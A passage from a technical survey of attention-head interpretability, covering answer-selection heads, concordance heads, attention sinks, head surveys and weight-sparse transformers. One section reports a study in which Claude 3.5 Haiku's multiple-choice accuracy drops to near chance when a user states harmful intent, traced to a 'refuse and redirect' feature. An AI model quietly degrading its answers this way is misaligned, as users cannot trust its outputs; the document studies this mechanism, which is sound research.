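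As an invented example, suppose the query feature adds 3 to the score of the correct option, 1945, and the bias adds 1, while the other two options score 0. The margin is then 4, and the correct option gets 96 percent of the attention across the three options. Without the query feature, the margin falls to 1 and the correct option gets 58 percent.

To test this account, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to one of the wrong options, which changed the model's answer. This is good causal evidence about selection, at least for this prompt. According to Luger and colleagues, the OV circuit then copies the answer's label, and the head they examined has a similar but broader role on ordinary text.

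QK attribution explains scores, but the attention weights depend on how scores compare across positions. If a head attends to B because something lowers the scores of A and C, the attributions for B won't show it. Researchers have to look for such effects by hand. The terms containing r and r′ can also be large, and nobody knows what the errors in them represent.

### Where "correct answer" comes from

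The account of the war question has two of the three parts of a single-token explanation, a selection rule and a copying step. The rule is "attend to the option marked correct", and its value depends on knowing how the model marked that option. Kamath and colleagues traced this back one step and found that the "correct answer" feature seemed to draw on a feature for 1945 as the end of the war, and on features for "end of World War 2" at the relevant words of the question. Errors in the sparse autoencoders hid the inputs from other tokens, so the explanation does not cover the step in which the model connects the war with the year.

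Kamath and colleagues learned more from yes-or-no questions. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. They found two sets of heads, which they called concordance and discordance heads, that compare "banana" directly with the colour word. They found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the colour in the question.

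In a concordance head, features for "yellow" on the query side and "banana" on the key side raise the attention score, so the head attends from the colour to "banana". In a discordance head, the same pair lowers the score. Replacing "yellow" with "red" reverses both effects. When a concordance head attends to "banana", it writes a feature for plausible properties, which contributes to a "correct answer" feature. A discordance head writes a feature for statements that don't fit. Making the replacement only in the heads' queries changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

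Both kinds of head attend to "banana", but neither copies it to the output. The answer depends on which kind attends to the word.

The same heads also seem to check sums. In "18+5=23", a feature at "23" for numbers five apart interacts with the "5". Again, there was no clear sign that the model had worked out the sum first. Kamath and colleagues did not establish how many kinds of fact these heads can check, or whether similar heads mark 1945 as correct.

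### Two ways to select an option

"The head attends to the correct option and copies its letter" describes two different mechanisms. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads attend to the label. Because the label comes before the option's text, it cannot contain information about whether that option is correct, so the query has to supply it. The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend to tokens at or after the option's text, when the model has read both the question and the option, so the key can contain this information. But the model must first have copied the letter from the label to that position.

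If the options come before the question, the second mechanism cannot work in this form. When the model processes "1945", the question has not yet appeared, so the model cannot mark that option as correct. Any information about which option is correct has to be computed later and reach the head through its query. The speculative account of the content gatherers, in which a summary of the question is matched with each option, would still work.

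The LessWrong post *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* uses prompts in both orders to argue against the "correct answer" account. Its tests covered only Llama 3 models and only the heads with the largest direct effects on the output. The author acknowledges that the tests would miss a circuit based on "correct answer" features if it acted indirectly or used the same heads as the circuit for prompts with the options first. The author also allows that such features might help other mechanisms. The post gives reason to doubt that these features fully explain multiple choice in every model, but it does not contradict the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where changing the feature changed the answer.

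### When a harmful purpose changes the answer

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used these heads to investigate a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly answers questions it would otherwise get right. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions and paired each with a statement that the user intended to use the answer for harm. Without the statements, the model answered every question correctly. With them, its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent (62 of 129). Guessing would score about 50 percent, so the model was not reliably choosing the wrong answer.

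The harmful context did not appear to change which answer the model represented as true, since the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93 percent of cases, though it was weaker than usual. Nor did a later component appear to reverse a correct selection by the heads, since the heads themselves often attended to the wrong option. This left the possibility that something interferes with the heads' selection.

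QK attribution pointed to a competing interaction. The usual pairing of "correct answer" with the need to answer a multiple-choice question still raised the score of the right option. But a second pairing, between a query-side feature and key-side features that detect harm, lowered scores. The query-side feature, which Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect", is active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean for 1,000 random pairs of features. "Refuse and redirect" had almost no interaction with "correct answer".

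The penalty affects the head's choice only if it differs between the two options. Suppose the right option normally scores 4 and the wrong one 0. If harm detection is stronger on the right option, which contains the information the user wants to misuse, the penalty might be 5 there and 0.5 on the wrong option. The scores would then be −1 and −0.5, and the head would slightly favour the wrong answer. Goel and colleagues did observe that the two options received similar attention, with the wrong one often slightly ahead.

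Two interventions support this account. When the researchers suppressed the "refuse and redirect" feature, accuracy rose to 93 percent. Suppressing it only in some of the heads' queries worked equally well, so the effect seems to act through attention. When they strengthened harm detection on the wrong option, accuracy rose to 81 percent. In the invented example, this raises the wrong option's penalty to match the right option's, which restores the original margin.

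By the same reasoning, weakening harm detection on the right option should also work, because it removes the larger penalty, but it did not work consistently. Goel and colleagues suggest that several features across many layers may detect harm, so suppressing one leaves the others active. Parts of the vectors that the features don't capture also interacted with "refuse and redirect". Either could explain the asymmetry, but Goel and colleagues had not tested these explanations.

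The study appeared in a collection of informal updates, which Anthropic's interpretability team asked readers to treat like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. But it is one of the more useful tests of a single-token explanation, because the explanation locates an unwanted change in the network and suggests how to undo it. The study does not show how the model determines whether an answer is correct or harmful, or when the behaviour arose. The base model, which has not been trained to be an assistant, still answered every question correctly when the harmful statements were included.

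### Smaller open models in 2026

Studies from 2026 have found related mechanisms in models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They extend the evidence to other model families, though not to larger models.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied when a model chooses its answer to a multiple-choice question. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's vectors, on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. In the middle layers, a probe could predict the model's choice using the vector at the line break after the last option, before the model had read "Answer". When they shuffled the labels without retraining the probe, it still identified the position of the chosen option but not its new letter. The letter became readable only near the end of the prompt, in later layers.

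This supports the idea that choosing an option and finding its letter are separate steps. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. When Wong and colleagues edited the probed directions at the line break after the last option, the output hardly changed. The same edit at the final bracket, just before the answer, had a large effect. So they showed that a probe can read the early choice at the line break, but not that the model uses what the probe reads there.

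*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where four models answered a question correctly, then changed their answer after reading an argument for a wrong option. The models did this for 34 to 63 percent of the arguments, depending on the model. The experiments on attention heads used only cases where the model switched clearly from the right answer to the one the argument supported.

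In Llama 3 8B, one head out of 1,024 had by far the largest effect. Replacing its output with the one it produced on the prompt without the argument raised the probability of the right answer by 47 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the next most important head. When Sun and colleagues restored only the first head's attention weights and left its values unchanged, the probability still rose by 42 points. The argument therefore changes the answer mostly by changing where this head attends. Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 7B also had one dominant head each. Qwen3 4B had two, and restoring both raised the probability of the right answer by 80 points.

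These heads attend mainly to the line break at the end of an option, so they resemble Chinchilla's content gatherers more than its correct-letter heads. They copy an identity code for the option, and these codes form another tetrahedron. Selection depends largely on a single direction in the vectors at the options. Raising an option's value along this direction made the models choose it more often, whether or not it was correct.

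The heads also influence answers outside persuasion. Sun and colleagues tested them on questions where extra information should change the answer from "cannot be determined" to a particular person or group. In each of the four models, one of these heads ranked first or second for its effect on the answer. A small trained correction to how the heads compute their keys raised accuracy on persuasive prompts by 12 to 41 points and preserved about 95 percent of the answers the models had got right without an argument.

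Sun and colleagues also traced the change in the selecting direction to heads in earlier layers that attend to key words in the argument, such as the name of the wrong answer. This explains how a persuasive argument can raise the score of a wrong option. They did not trace how the model's own knowledge gives the right option the highest score when there is no argument.

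## What attention heads do on ordinary text

Name movers and correct-letter heads are named for what they do on prompts that researchers wrote for a single task. Multiple-choice questions are a tiny share of the text a production model handles, so a head that selects answers very likely does something else most of the time. If its other work is unrelated to selecting answers, the name describes only an occasional use of the head and is a poor guide to what it will do on a new prompt.

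Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to study heads on the full distribution of text. It shows where a head attends in many ordinary passages and which pairs of features contribute to each attention score, according to QK attribution. They used it on four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They chose heads that scored high on some measure or that earlier work had described, so the four cases show what heads can do but not how common each behaviour is.

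### Abstract matching and literal copying

A looser form of the induction rule holds on ordinary text. Induction heads in early layers mostly match exact tokens. In the middle layers, Luger and colleagues found heads that match a word with its translation, a word with its opposite, or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

One of these heads matches rhymes. In a poem with a line ending in "dream", it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared before, so an ordinary induction head would have had no earlier copy to match. The largest interaction was between a query-side feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. As in any induction head, the OV circuit then used the identity of the attended token, here a line break, to raise that token's logit.

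So this head copies tokens literally, even though it matches them abstractly. The single-token explanation still works, but it has to include what counts as a match, which the attended token doesn't show.

Heads like this are also easy to miss. HeadVis computes an induction score by averaging a head's attention over exact repeats, so a head that matches by sound can score low. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version of the tool that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 open models and lets users rank them by an averaged induction score.

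### One head with three jobs

Anthropic's researchers knew one early-layer head as a line-width head. It attends from a line break to the previous one, which helps the model work out how many characters fit on a line. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues saw it also attend between the tokens of a year or a long word. For example, it attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

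The three behaviours might all be one job, such as finding the start of the current unit. Luger and colleagues checked this by collecting the head's queries, keys and outputs where its output was largest, and looking at the directions in which they varied most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors, so they were fairly confident that the jobs are distinct. They did not try the stricter test of building three separate heads that together reproduce the original.

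The head attends strongly from the last three digits of a year to the "1" only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the attention patterns and the features both suggested that it does so for any year from 1000 to 1999. The researchers found the cutoff by sweeping through the years in a fixed prompt. Such a sweep is not possible for a rule about names or arguments, for example.

An attention head can do several unrelated jobs and write the results in different directions, so a later layer can read the output of one job without the others. An explanation of the head on one kind of prompt can therefore be correct even if the head does unrelated work on other prompts. An MLP neuron, by contrast, always writes in the same direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them.

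Most attention heads may have several roles. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 90 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small have multiple unrelated roles. They broke each layer's combined attention output into features, measured how much of each feature came from each head, and then read through the ten features most specific to each of the 144 heads.

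Examining ten features can miss a role, in which case the true figure would be higher. But the method can also count one role several times. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this particular token comes next by induction". These are easy to group together because induction is a familiar operation. If a head applied an unfamiliar operation to many kinds of content, its features could easily look like unrelated roles.

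### A head that selects relevant content

The answer-selection head may be such a case. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud with no clusters. In every example that Luger and colleagues examined, the head's OV circuit copied the content stored at the attended token. Its QK circuit paired a query-side feature, active when the model was about to produce a certain kind of content, with a key-side feature for content of that kind that the model had marked as relevant.

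On a multiple-choice question, these were the "correct answer" feature and the feature for being about to give an answer. On a sentiment-classification prompt and on a dialogue between two speakers, different features filled the same two places. To test whether the head treats them alike, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up close to it. The closest ones represented other kinds of relevant content. These features are nearly at right angles to each other in the residual stream, so the head's own weights bring them together. When they ran the same test on the line-width head's job with years, they found only features about years.

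The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general job, but they had checked only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test. "It attends to whatever the model has marked as relevant" could fit almost any kind of retrieval. The multiple-choice explanation therefore seems to hold as a special case of a broader rule, but the broader rule predicts much less because it doesn't specify how earlier layers determine what is relevant.

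### Countries and their own cities

The fourth head, in the middle layers, attends mainly between places, with some people and sports teams. The examples suggested that it links things that don't belong together. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In a sentence that Luger and colleagues wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi but not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid.

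They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said that all five were in one country, when one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The rule is visible in the head's queries and keys. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way (1), at right angles (0) or in opposite directions (−1). After subtracting averages, Luger and colleagues found these mean values:

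| Vectors compared | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other countries' cities' keys | +0.01 |

The head turns a mild similarity into a strong mismatch, which lowers the scores of the country's own cities and leaves the foreign city with the highest score. An explanation that names only the attended token would omit the cause, which lies in the four tokens the head did not attend to.

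On ordinary text the rule was much less clear. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others involved several places in the same region with no odd one out. The same head attended from "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in the travel story about Zambia. The interaction that contributed most to that attention score was between an Ivory Coast feature on the query side and the Zambia feature stored at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, lowered the attention weight almost as much as replacing it with "Zambia". Luger and colleagues found the earlier head that had written the Zambia feature by searching for heads that attend from "a" to the only earlier word connected with Zambia.

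Here the country that doesn't fit does the attending, whereas in the test sentences a country attended to the city that didn't fit. Luger and colleagues think the test sentences isolated one narrow part of a broader behaviour.

### Why attention sinks have to be set aside

Four heads are too few to show what is typical, and attention sinks complicate surveys of many heads. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that on a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80 percent of its attention on the first token, which marks the beginning of the text. About 80 percent of its heads give this token an average weight of at least 0.3. Judged by attention weights alone, these heads would be among the most focused in the model.

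Attention heads retrieve almost nothing from the first token because its value vectors are so small. Its keys are short too, but according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the token still gets a high attention score because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when there is nothing to retrieve, so it needs a token to put the unused weight on. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends mostly to the first token. They argue that attending to the first token is useful because it keeps the model from mixing information between tokens too much. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the network if they had removed the beginning-of-sequence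 token.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how sinks form in Llama and Qwen models. An early layer writes enormous values into a few coordinates of the sink token's vector. Normalisation then turns this into nearly the same vector regardless of the text, which gives later heads a fixed target. But neither the enormous values nor the sinks seem strictly necessary, because the researchers could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text.

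An attention head can be active on one kind of text and dormant on another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on GitHub code but attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text. In a survey that used only Wikipedia, this head would appear to do nothing.

To remove the sink from the calculation, let A_0 be its weight and treat its value vector as zero. As *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows, the head's output is then approximately

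output = (1 − A_0) × Σ_j B_j W_O v_j, where B_j = A_j / (1 − A_0)

The sum covers every position except the sink. The weights B_j show how focused the head is on the remaining tokens, and 1 − A_0 is a gate that scales the result. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token, which is the sink, 0.08 to a name and 0.02 to everything else. Excluding the sink, 80 percent of its attention is on the name, but the gate is only 0.10. Another head might give 0.999 to the first token and 0.0008 to the name. It has the same 80 percent focus, but its output is a hundred times smaller. A survey that reports only the focus or only the gate can therefore mislead.

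It is also not always clear which tokens are sinks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports an attempt to give heads a dedicated sink, separate from the text. Some heads used it, but several continued to use the first token as their sink.

### A count of all the heads in Mistral-7B

The most detailed survey of ordinary text is by Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*. It covers all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an older open model, on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Sinks received 60 percent of the attention. Oskin sorted the rest by the position of the attended token:

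| Attended token | Share of attention outside sinks |
| --- | --- |
| The current token or one of the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| A content word further back | 18.4% |
| A function word (such as "the") or punctuation further back | 17.3% |
| A sentence start, number, format token or matching bracket | 5.8% |
| The token that induction would select | 3.4% |
| An earlier copy of the current token, or the token before that copy | 2.5% |

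Oskin divided these further into twelve named operations, such as "previous token" and "17 to 64 tokens back". In the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23 percent of attention outside sinks. By Oskin's criteria, one head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse.

This is good evidence that few heads in this model do only one of the twelve operations. It is weaker evidence about whether heads select single tokens, because the operations are defined by where a token is. A head that always put its full weight on one token would count as diffuse if that token was sometimes the previous one and sometimes 30 or 200 back, and a head that spread its attention over 500 distant content words would count as pure.

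Averaging also hides rare behaviour. If a head copies a name sharply on one token in a hundred and attends vaguely on the others, the average mostly reflects the vague attention. Oskin's broad definition of a sink includes the first 64 positions, all line breaks, and any token that receives more than 5 percent of a passage's attention. The count would therefore exclude a line-width head's attention to line breaks, and could exclude attention to a name that many later words refer to.

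Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) studied code rather than novels in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They used real Java files because they suspected that findings from hand-written prompts often fail to generalise. They trained an image model on the attention patterns of StarCoder2, a family of code models. From the patterns alone, they could predict with 55 to 70 percent accuracy, depending on the task, whether a completion would be correct. Attention patterns evidently contain some of the information about how well the model is doing, but not most of it.

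### How often copying predicts the next word

Oskin also tested how well copying predicts the model's output on the novels, using 16 "reader heads" that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. The rule was to predict whatever followed that occurrence. On one half of the novels, the rule applied at 20 percent of positions and was right 47 percent of the time. On the other half, it applied at 10 percent and was right 62 percent of the time.

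Many of these predictions can be made without attention heads, by counting which words tend to follow each other in the text. Adding the reader heads' rule to a forecaster based on such counts raised its agreement with the model by about 1.6 percentage points. Always copying from the latest occurrence added 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the best rule that used only the text added just under 1. The heads' rule therefore works better than the simple rules, but the gain is small. This gain understates what copying contributes, because the forecaster already gets the easy cases right.

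The heads' choices are also hard to state as a rule. In about a tenth of the cases where the copying rule applied, the heads were right and a rule based on the longest matching phrase was wrong. In about 80 percent of these cases, the words just before the chosen occurrence differed from those just before the current one. For example, after "to pay the", the heads attended to an earlier "to tell the", which was followed by "coach". Oskin observes that the heads usually pick an occurrence from the same scene or about the same thing. This summary is reasonable, but it can't predict which occurrence the heads will pick. Oskin did not ablate any heads, so it is unproven that the model relies on them for these predictions.

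Matching by meaning seems to work only over short distances in the models Oskin tested. When a question used the same word as a planted fact, Mistral-7B answered correctly about nine times in ten with the fact 32,000 tokens back, and Llama 3.1 70B did so at 128,000. When the question only described the thing, such as "pet" for a cat, the models still did well with the fact about 1,000 tokens back but almost always failed at the longer distances. So abstract matches like those of the rhyme head may be mostly local, at least in older models like these.

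*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports that in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, a small set of heads, mostly in later layers, does most of the long-range retrieval. Each head's retrieval score hardly changes from one document to another. This supports the idea that long-range retrieval is a real role, but the score does not show what kind of token a head attends to.

### Screening for known patterns

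Other surveys look for particular patterns. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, computed a selectivity score by dividing a head's attention to a target position by the attention that position would get if attention were uniform. In three models with about one billion active parameters (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE), 54 to 78 percent of heads attended mainly to the first token. Only three or four heads in each model passed the threshold for induction.

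Removing those few heads almost eliminated induction on random tokens. In Pythia 1B, for example, accuracy fell from 4.05 to 0.25 percent. But the intact models were right at most 5 percent of the time, so the test mostly concerns a task they fail. Pythia 1B's accuracy was also unstable. In one control, removing a random set of other heads from the same layers raised it to 36 percent.

Xu's tests on ordinary text are more convincing. At positions where the next token had appeared earlier, removing OLMoE's four induction heads lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, the same five heads passed the induction threshold before and after training switched to a different collection of web text. Induction heads therefore perform induction on ordinary text as well as on artificial prompts, though they may also do other things.

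The selectivity score is easy to misread. By the stated definition, with 256 tokens, the threshold of 50 for induction corresponds to an attention weight of only about 0.2, and no head could score much above 250. Yet Xu reports scores in the millions for some previous-token heads. Xu probably compared each head's attention to the target with its attention to other positions. If so, sinks can inflate the score. A head that gives 0.99 to the first token, 0.005 to the induction target and 0.005 to the other 254 tokens combined would have an induction score of about 250, although it is almost entirely inactive.

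A small weight can still matter. In Pythia 410M, one head scored 287 for the first token and 124 for induction. With only one label per head, it would count as a first-token head, but removing it halved the model's accuracy on induction.

Xu also reports that 17 to 19 percent of heads have an identifiable specialised function in three models with 124 to 410 million parameters. We can learn little from this figure, because Xu selected the top 21 percent of heads by another measure and then counted how many of those fit a known pattern, so the result could not have exceeded 21 percent in any model. A different method gave about 18 percent in two of the smaller models, but 5 to 27 percent in the three larger ones.

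A head's label can also change with the sample of text, though most labels are fairly stable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) classified 1,088 heads across several models and found that 35 to 63 percent were sink heads. On a new sample of the same type of input, 77 to 87 percent of heads kept their label.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, average how each head treats each pair of tokens over a large body of text, then measure how far the head's output in a given context departs from that average. Early in the training of Pythia models, replacing every head with its average left the models' predictions just as good, but this stopped being true around the time induction appeared. Ranking heads by how much they depart from their average recovers many known in-context learning heads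 without a list of patterns to look for. The ranking also picks out heads that track position, so a high rank shows that a head responds to context but doesn't establish that it retrieves a particular token.

### One behaviour in several heads

These surveys all treat the head as the unit of explanation, which may be wrong even for something as simple as attending to the previous token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into thousands of simple pieces, trained so that the model needs only a few of them on any given token. A piece can include weights from every head in a layer.

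One head in the model's second layer looks like a standard previous-token head, but it puts only about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token and also attends to punctuation and other boundaries. Other heads in the layer attend to the previous token too, though less strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues found that much of this attention comes from one query piece and one key piece, both active on nearly every token. Together, these pieces raise the attention scores of recent tokens in several heads. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in all the heads that had it.

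The heads are probably not merely redundant. Bushnaq and colleagues compared which parts of the residual stream each head reads and writes, and found little more overlap than they would expect by chance. One possible reason is that a single head can copy only part of what is stored at the previous token, so several heads carry different parts. They acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation was weak. If it is right, "the previous-token head copies the previous token" is an incomplete description, and studying that head alone would not reveal this.

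The decomposition is approximate. Keeping only the pieces identified as important for each token raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to about 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. The method also favours pieces that cover several heads, because it penalises one shared piece less than several separate ones. Removing a shared piece changes all those heads directly, so the drop in attention does not show that the heads depend on one another.

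A behaviour that can be understood only by considering several heads together would be harder to explain with single tokens. Luger and colleagues suspect that such behaviours exist but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. The previous-token case doesn't qualify because each head's contribution can be understood on its own.

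## Models trained to have simple attention circuits

Ordinary training only rewards predicting text well, so a model's attention heads can perform several functions, attend to many tokens or share work with other heads. Some researchers have changed the training so that simple explanations are more likely to be true. A team at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to zero, which leaves few connections between its parts. A team from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Oxford and ETH Zürich retrained existing models to attend to as few tokens as possible.

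### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every channel of the residual stream, where a channel is one entry in the vector at each position. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which most of these connections have a weight of exactly zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

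A neuron that can read only a few channels can't easily use a concept that the model has spread over hundreds of them. This pushes the model to give each concept one or two channels of its own.

The models are small. Most have eight layers, a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens and a context window of 256 tokens. They learned only from Python code written by GPT-4 models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive, so their full distribution is much narrower than GPT-2's.

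To look for circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they pruned as many nodes as possible from the model. A node is a neuron; one channel of a head's queries, keys or values; or a place where a layer reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

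For each node, the pruning algorithm learns a number that determines whether the node stays. If a node is removed, the algorithm freezes its activity at its average over the training data. The algorithm chooses the numbers to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. Gao and colleagues usually looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer, since e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86. They also found that removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task.

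### Closing a string

A Python string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. Gao and colleagues found a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges that chooses the right closing quote almost perfectly. For comparison, one attention head in GPT-2 small has almost 200,000 weights.

Suppose the code so far is print('hello world, and the model has to choose between ') and "). The tokeniser joins the bracket and the quote, so the opening token is (' and the text has four tokens: print, (', hello and world. With invented numbers, the circuit works like this:

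1. At each position, two neurons in the first MLP read the token. A quote detector is active on both (' and ("; say it outputs 1 at (' and 0 at the other three tokens. A quote-type classifier is positive on (" and negative on ('; say it outputs −1 at (' and 0 elsewhere.
2. In layer 10, one head uses the quote detector as its key. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the only thing that affects the score is whether a position holds an opening quote. If (' scores 6 and the others score 0, it gets a weight of e^6 / (e^6 + 3) ≈ 0.99.
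3. The head's value is the quote type, so the head outputs 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99.
4. This negative number raises the logit of ') and lowers the logit of "). If the string had opened with (", the attention weights would be the same and the output would be +0.99.

This is probably the cleanest single-token explanation of any behaviour in a trained language model. The head attends to the opening quote and copies its type, and nine weights are enough for the task. The explanation also holds in longer texts. With 256 tokens, the attention weight in this example falls to 0.61, but the output still has the right sign because every other position contributes zero.

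The explanation is less complete on other code. The query is not fully constant, since fixing it at one value raised the loss by 0.000026 per token across the training data. Removing the query altogether raised the loss by 0.000147 per token, so the constant accounts for about 80 percent of the query's effect. The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel also have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which this circuit uses nine.

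The circuit diagram also implies that the circuit would fail on text with two opening quotes of different types, such as `open("data.txt").write('done`. With a constant query and a key that responds equally to both quotes, the head would split its attention evenly, and the signals for the two types would cancel out. The full model may well avoid this, since Gao and colleagues note that some key channels grow over the course of the text, which makes heads attend more to recent tokens. However, none of the circuit's nine edges does this.

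### Counting brackets

A second circuit decides whether to close a Python list with ] or, if it is a list inside a list, with ]]. It doesn't select a token at all in its main step:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels, and one value channel of a head in layer 2 combines them into an open-bracket detector.
2. This head has a query close to zero and nearly constant keys, so it gives every token about the same weight. Its output is the average of the detector over the text, which serves as a measure of nesting depth.
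3. A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. It also has a strong attention sink. If the depth is low, nearly all its attention goes to the sink and it outputs almost nothing. If the depth is high, the text outscores the sink and the head raises the logit of ]].

The average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of open brackets. Suppose the circuit outputs ]] only when the average is above 0.15. With ten tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit gets both cases right. But if a longer inner list brings the text to 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, and the circuit outputs ] instead of ]].

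Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and found it in the full, unpruned model. They also predicted the opposite error. When they put a code comment with unmatched opening brackets before a flat list, which raises the average, the model closed the list with ]]. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These are strong tests because a short description of the circuit was enough to predict mistakes on inputs unlike those used to find it.

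To reach this description, Gao and colleagues manually removed parts that seemed redundant, including a second set of heads that does much the same averaging, and rescaled two nodes to compensate. The parts they left out have 1,217 edges to the rest of the network, compared with 283 for the parts they kept. They were "reasonably confident" in this account and "confident" in the one about quotes.

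A third circuit tracks whether a variable named "current" holds a set or a string. When the code contains current = set(), one head copies the name "current" to the position of set(). When the name appears again, a second head finds the position carrying it and copies the type from there. Like an induction circuit, this uses two selecting heads in a row. Gao and colleagues considered it only partly understood. Each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's work, and Gao and colleagues chose these tasks because the circuits looked simple.

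### The price of sparse weights

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

These models are inefficient partly because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros prevent them from working this way. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it, and conclude that models of this kind are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

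For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller and predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. But Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge. OpenAI acknowledged in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

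### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

A pruning algorithm searches so many possible circuits that it might find one that gives the right answers but that the model doesn't use. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested this with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights. Drori confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, the advantage was smaller, and one of the three sparse models didn't have it. The circuits also looked interpretable, but four experiments suggest that some were not faithful.

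In the first, Drori pruned a model for a nonsense task. In the ordinary version of the task, the model predicts the pronoun that follows text such as "when leo ran to the beach,". In the nonsense version, it must predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would learn this from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95 percent accuracy. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the real behaviour is easier to find, but not much easier.

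In the second experiment, a head in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name, as a single-token explanation would predict. The pruned circuit for the same task has no queries or keys, so this head attends equally to every token. It can still do the task because the only remaining value channels are active on names and almost inactive on other tokens. If the text has eight tokens, the head moves an eighth of the name's signal and almost nothing else. Someone who read the pruned circuit would conclude that the head averages over tokens, although in the full model it selects one.

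Drori also found nodes that play different roles in the pruned circuit and the full model. One is negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another detects questions in the pruned circuit, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence doesn't show whether the sentence was a question.

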